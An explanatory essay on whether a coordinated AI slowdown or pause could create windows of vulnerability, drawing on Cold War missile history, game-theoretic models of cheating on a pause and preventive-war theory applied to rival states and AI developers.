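# Can a coordinated AI slowdown create dangerous windows of vulnerability?

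## What is a coordinated AI slowdown, and how could it leave someone exposed?

A coordinated AI slowdown is an agreement by two or more developers or states to stop or limit the advance of AI capabilities. Most of its advocates worry that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, before anyone knows how to control it. Slowing down would give researchers more time to work on safety and governments more time to prepare. But the parties are rivals, and one may slow down while another does not. The agreement might therefore create a window of vulnerability, a limited period in which one party can gain a lasting advantage before the others can respond.

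Most proposals work through compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI. Chips also suit a treaty because they are physical objects. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, add that frontier AI work takes thousands of chips, which are expensive, specialised and made by few firms. Algorithms matter too, since better ones get more capability out of the same chips, but they are harder to control because they can be copied onto a memory stick.

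Small leads matter in AI because of a possible intelligence explosion, in which progress becomes very fast because AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. Scher and colleagues think such a loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. A six-month lead is a temporary advantage in most industries, but if AI research starts to speed itself up, six months might be enough for a decisive lead, meaning the other side cannot recover.

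### Four ways to slow down

A full pause stops all work that advances the frontier, with no set date for restarting. A moratorium with an end date stops the same work for a fixed term, such as six months or five years. The end date makes signing easier because each party knows roughly what it stands to lose, but everyone also knows when to have their chips and plans ready. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might cut the risk substantially but still be too short, since nobody knows how hard the safety problem is.

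A cap on compute leaves developers free to work below a set size of training run, usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, or FLOP. A fixed cap restricts capability less as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed for a given level of capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train it with a hundredth of the chips. So the cap has to come down over time, or the parties have to limit research as well.

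Staged scaling limits AI capability or compute and raises the limit to the next level only after developers have met set safety conditions.

Who can join a slowdown agreement depends largely on who can verify and enforce it. A company can pause alone or with its competitors, for a fixed term or indefinitely, and it can write a compute cap or staged scaling into its own rules. But it cannot inspect a foreign laboratory, and it can do little if a competitor backs out. A state can impose any of these four forms of slowdown on firms in its territory. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, favoured starting with national regulation in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He wanted the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One measure he proposed would require companies to use 80% of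 their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research. Covering all the world's frontier developers requires several states, and the two most detailed proposals both begin with the United States and China.

### Two draft treaties

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published their draft in November 2025. It is effectively a full pause, enforced mainly through a compute cap. The United States and China would lead a coalition, sit on its executive council and press every other state to join. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is well below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in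 2025, outside a monitored site. Because better algorithms would make the cap less effective, the coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, though people could go on using existing models. The restrictions would last until conditions had changed, for instance until safety researchers had a years-long record of solving the relevant problems, which could take decades. The draft aims to prevent human extinction, and Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its technological lead for that purpose.

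The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and published in July 2026, is a story about the coming years that Kokotajlo and his five co-authors offer as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, other countries join, developers publish all their AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, describes what is essentially staged scaling. Nearly all chips go into data centres that both sides can audit. A ceiling on capability applies to everyone, and both governments raise it at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they hold it at the level of top human experts while AI systems of that level work on the safety problem. Semafor described the plan as a pause of a couple of years, which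 fits one stage of it at most. The deal also requires newly built data centres to be destroyed if it breaks down. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo said the plan was meant to give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings. He and his co-authors put the chance of anything like the plan happening at 5 to 20%.

The two groups disagree about how long a halt should last. Scher and colleagues worry about stopping too briefly, while Alexander, explaining Plan A, considers a very long halt dangerous in itself. He argues that arms agreements decay, citing the Iran nuclear deal and New START, the last US–Russian treaty on strategic weapons, which expired in 2026. He adds that hidden projects would have more years to work, and that chips and algorithms would improve until a university laboratory could train something dangerous, at which point inspectors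 could not find every offender. However, in the discussion under its announcement of Plan A, the AI Futures Project described its "Plan S", a longer and fuller halt, as a serious proposal that might even be better.

### The missiles behind the phrase

"Window of vulnerability" comes from an American argument about Soviet missiles. In 1972 the two superpowers agreed to limit missile launchers but not how many warheads each missile could carry, and Soviet engineers spent the decade fitting more. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes how American debate by the late 1970s often took for granted that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90% of US land-based missiles in their silos, using some 210 of its own 1,400. The United States planned to field new missiles in the mid to late 1980s. The window was the few years before they arrived, when Moscow might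 attack or, more plausibly, push harder in a crisis.

President Reagan announced on 2 October 1981 that "a window of vulnerability is opening" as he presented a programme of new bombers, submarines and missiles. A reporter asked when the window was, since officials had given dates from the present to 1987. According to the transcript at the Reagan Library (1981), Reagan answered that in some areas the country was already facing it, and named the NATO front and the balance at sea, neither of which involved missile silos.

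Two years later the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), known as the Scowcroft Commission, considered where to base the new MX missile. It accepted that Soviet missiles could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos, but it objected to looking at silos "in isolation", because a Soviet planner had to deal with the bombers too. If he timed both strikes to land together, the launch of his land-based missiles would give the bombers warning to take off. If he launched everything at once, his submarine missiles would hit the bomber bases more than a quarter of an hour before his land-based missiles reached the silos, and the United States could fire its missiles in the interval. In either case, American submarines would still be at sea. The commission therefore recommended putting 100 MX missiles into existing silos, whose vulnerability had caused the alarm, while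 engineers designed a smaller missile for the 1990s.

They still took the underlying worry seriously. They wrote that a lasting condition in which one side could destroy the other's strategic targets, without the other being able to reply in kind, would be "extremely unstable over the long run". The Heritage Foundation's *One Cheer for the Scowcroft Commission* argued that they had not taken the worry seriously enough, and that a remedy in the early 1990s would come too late.

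Soviet archives have since undercut the premise. US intelligence put the accuracy of the improved Soviet missiles at 220 to 280 metres, but Soviet planners put it at 350 to 400 metres, based on their own flight tests. Podvig estimates that by 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the capability that American analysts had attributed to it ten years earlier. American accuracy improved faster. Von Hippel (2024) observes in *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* that the MX and the submarine-launched Trident II then opened a window of vulnerability for Soviet silos.

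Some of this carries over to AI. An agreement that limits things inspectors can count pushes competition towards things they can't, so a limit on launchers shifts it to warheads and a limit on chips shifts it to algorithms. If enough people believe in a window of vulnerability, that belief can also drive policy even when the window does not exist.

### A leader, a follower and six months

Suppose a leader and a follower are six months apart, which is about how long Scher and colleagues estimate the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up if the United States paused alone. Suppose both agree to stop. Purely for illustration, suppose also that the leader is twelve months of normal work away from a decisive capability, and the follower eighteen.

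One danger is a secret advance that succeeds before anyone can respond effectively. Breakout time is how long a party would need, from the decision to break the limits, to reach a decisive capability. The advance succeeds if breakout time is shorter than the time the other side needs to discover the violation and respond effectively. If discovery takes ten months and an effective response takes four more, the other side needs fourteen months in total. A follower that cheats at full speed and needs eighteen months would be stopped four months before it finished, while a leader that needs only twelve would finish two months before the response took effect. A pause that freezes everyone in place therefore leaves whoever was ahead with the shortest breakout time, even though the laggard may seem more likely to cheat.

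A developer working in secret probably couldn't move at full speed. Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a project running on those would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would leave the world's chips intact, so a state that openly abandoned it might move fast. If the parties had destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, that state might need ten years or more to rebuild, but in the meantime everyone would lose the AI services that run on those chips.

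Fear can do harm even if nobody cheats. Suppose the follower suspects that the leader has secretly restarted. It expects to face a rival it can never match in a year, but today it can still sabotage or bomb that rival's data centres. Striking now because one expects to be weaker later is a preventive attack. (A pre-emptive attack is a response to an attack that seems imminent.) The leader has a similar motive if it suspects the follower, since its six-month lead would be shrinking while it stands still. Promises do little to reassure either side, because whoever pulls ahead will then gain by breaking them. In the missile debate, American analysts knew quite well how many missiles the Soviet Union had but were wrong about what the missiles could do. An inspector who has counted every chip could similarly be wrong about what the AI can do.

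The agreement may also last for years and then do damage when it ends. Unless the parties stop the chip factories, computing power that isn't used for frontier training builds up, which people in the field call a compute overhang. Kokotajlo expects that if a deal collapsed, the racers would start again with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. If research sped up in proportion to compute, a tenfold increase would cut the time needed for six months of progress to eighteen days. The actual speed-up would be smaller because research needs more than compute, but even a much smaller one would remove most of the time the leader once had to check one system before building the next. *Additional research for Plan A* relays a criticism from the researcher Tom Davidson that the project's plan piles up "dry tinder" in this way, and suggests a version that limits the chips themselves.

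### Compared with an open race

All of these dangers also exist in some form without an agreement. In an open race, the leader can use its twelve-month lead to reach the decisive capability without breaking a promise or alerting an inspector. The follower has the same reason to attack, and may have it sooner. Everyone is also already developing AI as fast as they can, without a treaty having to collapse first.

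A window of vulnerability is therefore an argument against a slowdown only to the extent that it is worse than the windows an open race would create, for example because it is more likely to occur or harder to recover from. The comparison has to cover the same years in both cases. A pause that moves the danger from 2030 to 2040 has not removed it. Ten more years of safety research may reduce the danger, while ten more years of chip production may increase it.

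Both groups of drafters believe their own treaty passes. Scher and colleagues list their treaty's drawbacks and judge racing worse. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even with Plan A in force, compares that to playing Russian roulette with everyone, and still prefers the plan to every alternative he can see. Both groups are defending their own designs, and their verdict depends heavily on how likely they think a race is to end in AI nobody controls. A reader who puts that risk near zero could accept every number in the example above and still prefer racing.

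## When does cheating on a pause pay?

A secret advance is a danger only if somebody would want to make one. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to work out when a party to a pause would gain by cheating.

Two parties, which could be companies or governments, each choose to pause or advance without seeing the other's choice. A party gets C if both pause, R if both advance, T if it advances alone and S if it pauses alone. The table shows one party's payoffs, with made-up numbers. The other party faces the same payoffs.

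| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Party pauses | C = 3 | S = 1 |
| Party advances | T = 4 | R = 2 |

Each side does better by advancing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other pauses, and 2 instead of 1 if the other advances. Both therefore advance and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call any game with this ordering of payoffs, T > C > R > S, a prisoner's dilemma.

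### Punishment and delay

A real pause would last months or years, so a cheater has to consider what the other side will do when it finds out. Suppose each party pauses until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then races forever. Suppose also that a payoff one round from now counts for δ times as much as the same payoff today, where δ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient party. Finally, suppose a violation goes undetected for k rounds (the detection delay).

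A party that keeps the agreement gets C in every round, which adds up to C/(1 − δ) after discounting. A cheater gets T for k rounds and R from then on, which adds up to [T(1 − δᵏ) + Rδᵏ]/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

C ≥ T(1 − δᵏ) + Rδᵏ,

which rearranges to

δᵏ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With the numbers in the table, the right-hand side is 1/2. If δ is 0.9, then δᵏ is 0.53 after six rounds and 0.48 after seven, so inspectors could take up to six rounds to catch a cheater, and the cheater would still end up worse off. If T rises to 10, the right-hand side becomes 7/8. Inspectors would then have to catch the cheater within one round, because δᵏ is 0.9 after one round, which is more than 7/8, but 0.81 after two. If T is above 12, even one round is too long.

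The tolerable delay depends heavily on patience, δ. With δ at 0.99, it is 68 rounds when T is 4 and 13 when T is 10. A company that is running out of money, or a government that expects to lose the next election, probably has a lower δ.

The payoff from racing, R, also matters. If racing is so dangerous that R is 1 instead of 2, the original six rounds become ten, because the cheater has more to lose when the race resumes. But resuming the race also hurts the side that carries out the threat. Once the violation is discovered, both sides would do better by returning to the pause, and a cheater who expects to be forgiven has less to fear.

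### A lead that ends the game

The formula assumes that the other side can still punish the cheater after finding out, but a cheater with a decisive lead can't be punished. If it is certain to gain that lead before anyone reacts, it collects T forever, which beats C no matter how patient it is.

Cheating can pay even when the chance of gaining a decisive lead is fairly small. Suppose δ is 0.9 and inspectors always catch a cheater after one round, but the cheater may already have a decisive lead by then. Cheating pays if the chance of such a lead is above 44% when T is 4, or above 3% when T is 10.

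The online essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that every call for a coordinated pause relies on the Folk Theorem, which shows that patient players can sustain cooperation in a game with no known end. Nuclear deterrence fits the theorem reasonably well, because everyone would notice a nuclear attack within minutes and could retaliate. But a laboratory might secretly cross the decisive threshold while its work still looked like ordinary software development or safety research.

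Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), three researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, also doubt that the standard theorem fits. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work, as a one-time event that ends the game. The researchers still find conditions under which two countries would hold back.

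### When the cheater may lose control

So far we have assumed that a cheater controls what it builds. Suppose it loses control with probability p, and the resulting catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone. With T at 10, cheating is worth 10 × (1 − p) on average, compared with 3 for a joint pause. The two are equal when p is 0.7, so if the risk is above 70%, cheating just once is worth less than a joint pause, even if nobody would ever punish it.

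The 70% threshold depends heavily on the payoff assigned to catastrophe. In the example, catastrophe is worth 0 and pausing alone is worth 1, which makes human extinction only slightly worse than falling behind. If catastrophe is worth −60, the threshold drops to 10%.

Even when the risk is high, a party does better to race if its rival will race anyway, because the danger exists either way. If a catastrophe is again worth 0 and a second racer adds no risk, racing against a racing rival is worth 2 × (1 − p), while pausing alone is worth 1 × (1 − p). The game therefore has two stable outcomes, in which both parties pause or both race, and both prefer the pause. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep their posts, while any of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

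In a stag hunt, the outcome depends on how far each side trusts the other. At a risk of 75%, a party should pause if it thinks its rival is at least one-third likely to pause too. Neither side would gain by cheating on a partner it trusted, so if the pause fails, the cause is mistrust.

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how mistrust can cause an arms race. In its model, two governments decide whether to buy new weapons. Each almost certainly prefers that neither side arms, but neither can see the other's exact preferences, and there is a tiny chance that the other is a type that always arms. Suppose that chance is 1%. Some types of government are nervous enough to arm against a 1% threat. If they make up another 2% of the possible types, the threat rises to 3%, and some governments that would have tolerated 1% arm too. The process can continue until every type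 arms. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race can be certain even when the always-aggressive type is extremely rare, provided each side is uncertain enough about how much the other gains or loses by arming.

They also found that talking can cut the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero. Every government wants its rival to stay unarmed, so each seems to have a reason to call itself peaceful. But in the model, governments that care most about matching the other side do better by sending a hawkish message, which makes the rival more likely to arm but removes doubt about what the rival will do. Because different types send different messages, the messages carry information. The always-aggressive type still falsely calls itself peaceful, so talking works only if that type is rare. In a prisoner's dilemma, talking achieves nothing because each side wants to advance regardless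 of what the other says.

### A pause with a known end

Suppose two parties in a prisoner's dilemma agree to pause for exactly ten rounds. In round ten they have no future cooperation to protect, so both cheat. In round nine both know the other will cheat next time anyway, so they gain nothing by cooperating and cheat then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so the pause never starts. This seems to rule out a moratorium with an end date, and Abraham and colleagues confirm that constant acceleration is the only equilibrium when countries repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times.

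One response is to leave the end date open, so that nobody can identify a last round and reason back from it. If a pause has a 5% chance of ending after each round, parties with a δ of 0.95 behave as if it were about 0.9, and the earlier formula applies. Staged scaling has no fixed end date, and neither does the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would last until conditions had changed. The protection may weaken, though, as the parties see the conditions being met and guess that the end is near.

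Another reply is that real parties don't know each other's intentions. Suppose a government thinks its rival will either pause for as long as the government does (an honest rival) or cheat at once. Ignore discounting and use the original payoffs, with ten rounds to go. Against an honest rival, waiting until the last round to cheat yields 31, while cheating immediately yields 22. Against a rival that cheats at once, waiting scores one point less than cheating immediately. The government should therefore wait if it sees at least a 10% chance that the rival is honest. With n rounds left, the required chance is 1/n. An opportunist can do the same calculation and will probably wait as well, so a fairly small chance of honesty can sustain a pause until shortly before it ends. This reply fails if cheating brings a decisive lead, because the cheater then has no reason to care what its rival does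 in later rounds.

The parties can also change how the pause ends. If everyone expects to share in whatever follows, the last round may not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which case the backward reasoning has no starting point. Plan A partly does this through open research and a shared capability ceiling, so a party that moved early would gain less because its rival would soon have the same systems.

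A commenter under *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* pointed out that a pause is meant to make advanced AI safer to build, but the safer it becomes, the more attractive it is to build it first. In the example above, research that cut the risk of losing control from 80% to 40% would raise the expected payoff of cheating from 2 to 6, while a joint pause would still be worth 3. The parties would be back in a prisoner's dilemma because their safety research had succeeded. They would need to have agreed beforehand on how the pause would end.

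Backward induction can also favour stopping. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose research may trigger a disaster that ends all profits. Each firm can stop permanently, and the other sees this at once. Past a certain level of risk, a firm whose rival has stopped prefers to stop as well. Its rival knows this and can safely stop first, so neither firm goes beyond that level. But if firms learn of a stop only after a long enough delay, there is also an equilibrium in which both race until disaster. Even with a shorter delay, each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

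### What the race models assume and find

Several researchers have modelled the race in more detail. Their models mostly leave out any agreement, but they help to show what value R might have and what might change it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. The model also includes enmity between teams, which ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

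More enmity always makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, more information can also raise the risk. If two teams with enmity 1 and μ equal to 2 know nobody's capability, including their own, both choose full safety and the chance of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own capability, the formulas give a 33% chance, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up. If both know everything, the chance is 42%, because teams that can see they are closely matched both reduce safety. When the teams know nothing, having five of them instead of two raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60%.

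If knowing a rival's capability always made a race more dangerous, this would be a problem for a pause, since inspectors have to find out how advanced each side is. But Armstrong and his co-authors assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model, a weaker state may well win by chance when "decisiveness" is low, while a tiny lead all but guarantees victory when it is high. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change the result. They also found that knowing the rival's capability can reduce the danger. States compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive.

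The paper illustrates this with two episodes from 1957. After the launch of Sputnik showed how close the two countries were, the United States sped up its delayed satellite programme and reached orbit within four months. In the missile race, Washington relied on guesses and Khrushchev's boasts and greatly overestimated the Soviet force. By 1961 the United States had built 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented much of that build-up. Cases like these make it plausible that information about a rival can either speed up a race or restrain it, but they don't show which effect would be stronger in AI. If a small lead in AI can trigger an intelligence explosion, the race is highly decisive, and openness between close rivals could then make things worse once a pause had failed.

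Abraham and colleagues ask when two countries would want to race in the first place. Each country chooses between normal development and an accelerated path that gives less attention to safety. Neither can halt completely, and exactly one of them is certain to build AGI. If both choose the same path, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Being first is worth A and being second is worth B, and if either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra risk. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

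(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, and that being first is worth 8 points more than being second. Accelerating then has an expected gain of 1.6 points. If the shared risk lowers each country's expected value by less than that, each accelerates whatever the other does. If the loss is larger, holding back together and racing are both stable.

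In the repeated version of the model, the countries choose round after round until AGI arrives. In the simplest case, each country fixes its policy at the start. If the loss from the shared risk is 1, the net incentive to accelerate is 0.6. When AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, both countries will hold back if careful development earns about 0.07 more per round than accelerating. When the chance is 50%, careful development has to earn 0.6 more. The closer AGI appears to be, the more careful development must earn per round to keep the countries from accelerating.

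This applies more directly to a slowdown than to a full pause, because both countries keep developing AI. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments see the same risks, and that one country accelerating is as dangerous as both accelerating. If a second country accelerating adds to the danger, a government has more reason to hold back even when its rival does not.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and pausing together is not. When the danger is moderate, either can be an equilibrium. When it is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which a leader that has gone too far waits for safety research or its rival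 to catch up. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built until they release it, because a cheater can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma at all?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the claim that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. They identify this claim as central to the case for racing, and people who say that nobody can stop the race often assume it. They argue that racing increases the risks, may bring smaller benefits than people think, and makes rivals more likely to race.

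*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, posted online in 2026 by a philosophy teacher, expresses the disagreement as a threshold for the chance of catastrophe. Let a joint pause be worth 0, winning with a controllable AI be worth W, and catastrophe be worth −D. If the chance of catastrophe is q, building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD. That is worse than a joint pause when q is above W/(W + D), and the game is then a stag hunt. The threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, according to the essay.

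The essay was partly a response to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that AI is unlike nuclear weapons. A country can keep nuclear weapons without using them and retaliate if attacked. But if a rival secretly builds superintelligence and keeps it under control, Ash wrote, other countries have no time to build their own in response. He concluded that deterrence can't work unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

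The harm from losing the race does not affect the essay's threshold, but it does affect how much each side must trust the other before pausing. Suppose racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the two sides would be equally likely to win if both raced. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a party should pause when it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause too. If losing is five times as bad, that figure rises to 71%. So Ash's fear does not turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it makes a pause considerably harder to reach.

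*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for states, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, its formulas imply that both will race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each will pause even if the other races. When one state is well ahead, there is also a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. But in this model a state that pauses can still win, so it gives up less by pausing than it would under a complete halt.

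*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to the opposite conclusion. Normally, the more harm a mistake would do, the more a competitor gains by waiting. In the paper's model, the fear of coming second can cancel this gain, and players then race however large the catastrophe would be. The risk of a shared catastrophe deters players only if they believe that holding back makes it less likely. A government that is sure its rival will build the system anyway doesn't believe this, which is also why racing remains a stable outcome in a stag hunt.

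*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that a government cannot know how likely its rival is to cheat secretly, so it should choose whatever limits its greatest possible regret. The worst outcome of pausing is permanent subordination to a rival that cheated, while the worst outcome of cheating is getting caught and suffering sanctions or an attack. On that comparison, the government should cheat. But the comparison leaves out the possibility that the cheater loses control of its own AI, which could be worse than subordination. When a commenter raised this, the author granted that winning might then be a gamble rather than a clear reward, but replied that a rival still couldn't tell safety research from cheating.

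The author also worried that a pause would favour the most reckless, since those who fear the technology least are likely to be the ones who cheat. This is a serious problem for the stag hunt argument, because two governments can be playing different games. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% wants to pause with a partner it trusts, while one that puts it at 5% wants to cheat whoever its partner is. If neither knows what the other really believes, the worried government may race too.

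## When would a government strike first rather than fall behind?

A government that stops trusting a pause can join the race, or it can attack its rival while it still expects to win. But war takes lives and money from both sides, so two governments that know the odds could both do better by dividing what they dispute roughly as a war would have. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon set out to explain why governments sometimes fail to reach such a deal.

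Fearon found two main reasons why governments go to war instead of reaching a settlement. Governments hide or exaggerate their strength to get better terms, and so misjudge each other. They may also face a commitment problem, in which one government doesn't believe the other's promise because the other will later gain by breaking it. A commitment problem can cause a war even between governments that know everything about each other, and Fearon thinks it explains preventive attacks.

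### Why a fair offer fails

Suppose two governments dispute something worth 1 point each round, such as influence over a region, and the winner of a war would keep all of it forever. The declining side would win a war today with probability q, but from the next round on only with probability q − Δ. A war would subtract c_D points from the declining side's payoff and c_R from the rising side's, once. Both sides again discount later payoffs by a factor of δ per round.

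If the declining side attacks now, it expects

q/(1 − δ) − c_D.

If it waits, the rising side can try to buy it off. In this round the rising side can hand over everything, which is worth 1. From the next round it could expect (1 − q + Δ)/(1 − δ) − c_R by fighting, so it will never settle for less than that. The whole stake from then on is worth 1/(1 − δ), which leaves at most (q − Δ)/(1 − δ) + c_R for the declining side. Waiting is therefore worth at most

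1 + δ[(q − Δ)/(1 − δ) + c_R].

The declining side strikes if the first expression is larger than the second. Since q/(1 − δ) minus δq/(1 − δ) is just q, the comparison simplifies to

δΔ/(1 − δ) > (1 − q) + c_D + δc_R.

A declining government has reason to strike first when it would lose more in later rounds, because its chances have fallen, than it can gain by waiting. By waiting, it can gain one round of having everything instead of only a share, plus the costs of war that both sides avoid. The rival's costs count because the rival would give up that much to avoid fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the general rule that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one round than peace would save the two sides together.

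If q = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, the whole stake is worth 10 points. When Δ is 0.3, the left side is 2.7, and the declining side attacks unless the expected losses from war raise the right side to at least 2.7. If both sides would lose equally, each would have to lose about 1.2 points, or 12% of the stake, to prevent an attack. When Δ is only 0.05, the left side is 0.45, and the declining side attacks only if each side would lose less than about 0.03 points. War always causes greater losses than that, so in practice the declining side waits.

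The two sides can't just agree on a split, because the rising side would no longer accept it once it grew stronger. Suppose that Δ is 0.3 and each side would lose 1 point by fighting. A war now would be worth 5 to the declining side and 3 to its rival. Both would prefer a permanent 60:40 split, which would be worth 6 and 4. But by the next round the rising side could expect 6 from a war, so it would no longer accept 4. The declining side foresees this. It can count on at most 4.6 if it waits, so it goes to war now for the 5.

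Fearon stresses that a declining state may fear the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. This motive for striking first doesn't require either side to misread the other or want conquest for its own sake.

He is also more pessimistic than the formula, because he assumes that the rising side will dictate terms once it has grown stronger and keep everything that peace saves. Under those assumptions, with Δ at 0.3, the declining side would attack even if war did it almost 5 points of damage, half of everything at stake.

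A patient government is less tempted to cheat, but it is more tempted to launch a preventive attack because it cares more about a permanent loss of power. If δ were 0.5 instead of 0.9, a fall of 0.3 would not provoke a government to attack even if war caused it no losses.

The speed of the shift also matters. If the same fall of 0.3 were spread over six rounds, at 0.05 a round, and each side would lose 1 point in a war, the rising side could concede enough in every round to keep its rival from attacking. An intelligence explosion would be dangerous partly because it would leave no time for gradual concessions.

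### What a pause does to the calculation

A pause that both sides can verify keeps Δ close to zero. With the numbers above, a government would not attack over a fall of less than about 0.044, even if war cost nothing. An open race does not guarantee that Δ stays that small. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two reasons to the period before one state builds superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war even without a pause.

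A government may be tempted to strike first when it suspects that its rival is secretly close to a decisive capability. Suppose the rival's success would reduce the government's chance of winning a war from 0.6 to zero. The expected reduction is then 0.6 times the probability that the suspicion is right. If each side would lose 1 point in a war, the government should attack once that probability passes 43%. If it thinks it can stop the project by sabotage, and each side would lose 0.2 points, the threshold falls to 14%.

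These thresholds depend heavily on the losses an attack would bring. In this example, even a government certain that its rival was cheating would hold back if each side lost more than about 2.6 points in a war, roughly a quarter of the stake. Losses in a nuclear war would surely be greater. A government would therefore be tempted mainly by attacks it expected to stay small, but those attacks could still escalate.

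A secret project also shifts more power during a pause than during a race, because in a pause the other side has stopped development and every month of undetected work adds a full month to the cheater's lead.

Fearon mentions that the rising side can avert an attack by giving away some of its new strength, as European powers did when they let their neighbours take compensating territory. Plan A's open research works in a similar way. But this remedy has its own commitment problem, because whatever is given away may be a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. The Soviet Union then invaded. A leader that handed over chips or models to reassure a follower would also worry that the follower would use them to press for more.

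### Striking on suspicion

The discussion so far has been about shifts in power that happen without a decision, as when one country's economy grows faster than another's. But a government has to decide to break out of a pause, and its rival may notice. Debs and Monteiro (2014) model this difference in *Known Unknowns*. If everyone can see a military investment when it begins, the other side can threaten to attack before the investment adds any strength. Investing is then pointless, so neither the shift nor the war happens. This reasoning depends on a delay between spending the money and gaining the strength. The political scientist David Lake, replying on the blog Duck of Minerva, describes that delay as the opening for a preventive war.

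A government that can hide the investment may hope to reveal its new strength only once it is too late to stop. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro apply the model to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Washington feared weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, so the case also shows that a government can face a preventive war even if it has not cheated. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* makes the same point about Iran, which has always called its nuclear programme peaceful but would do so even if the programme were meant for weapons.

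During a pause, even the government being inspected therefore has a reason to accept inspections, because they protect it from an attack based on a mistake. Inspections also make the threat of attack a stronger deterrent, since a threat deters only a government that expects its rival to detect a violation in time to act.

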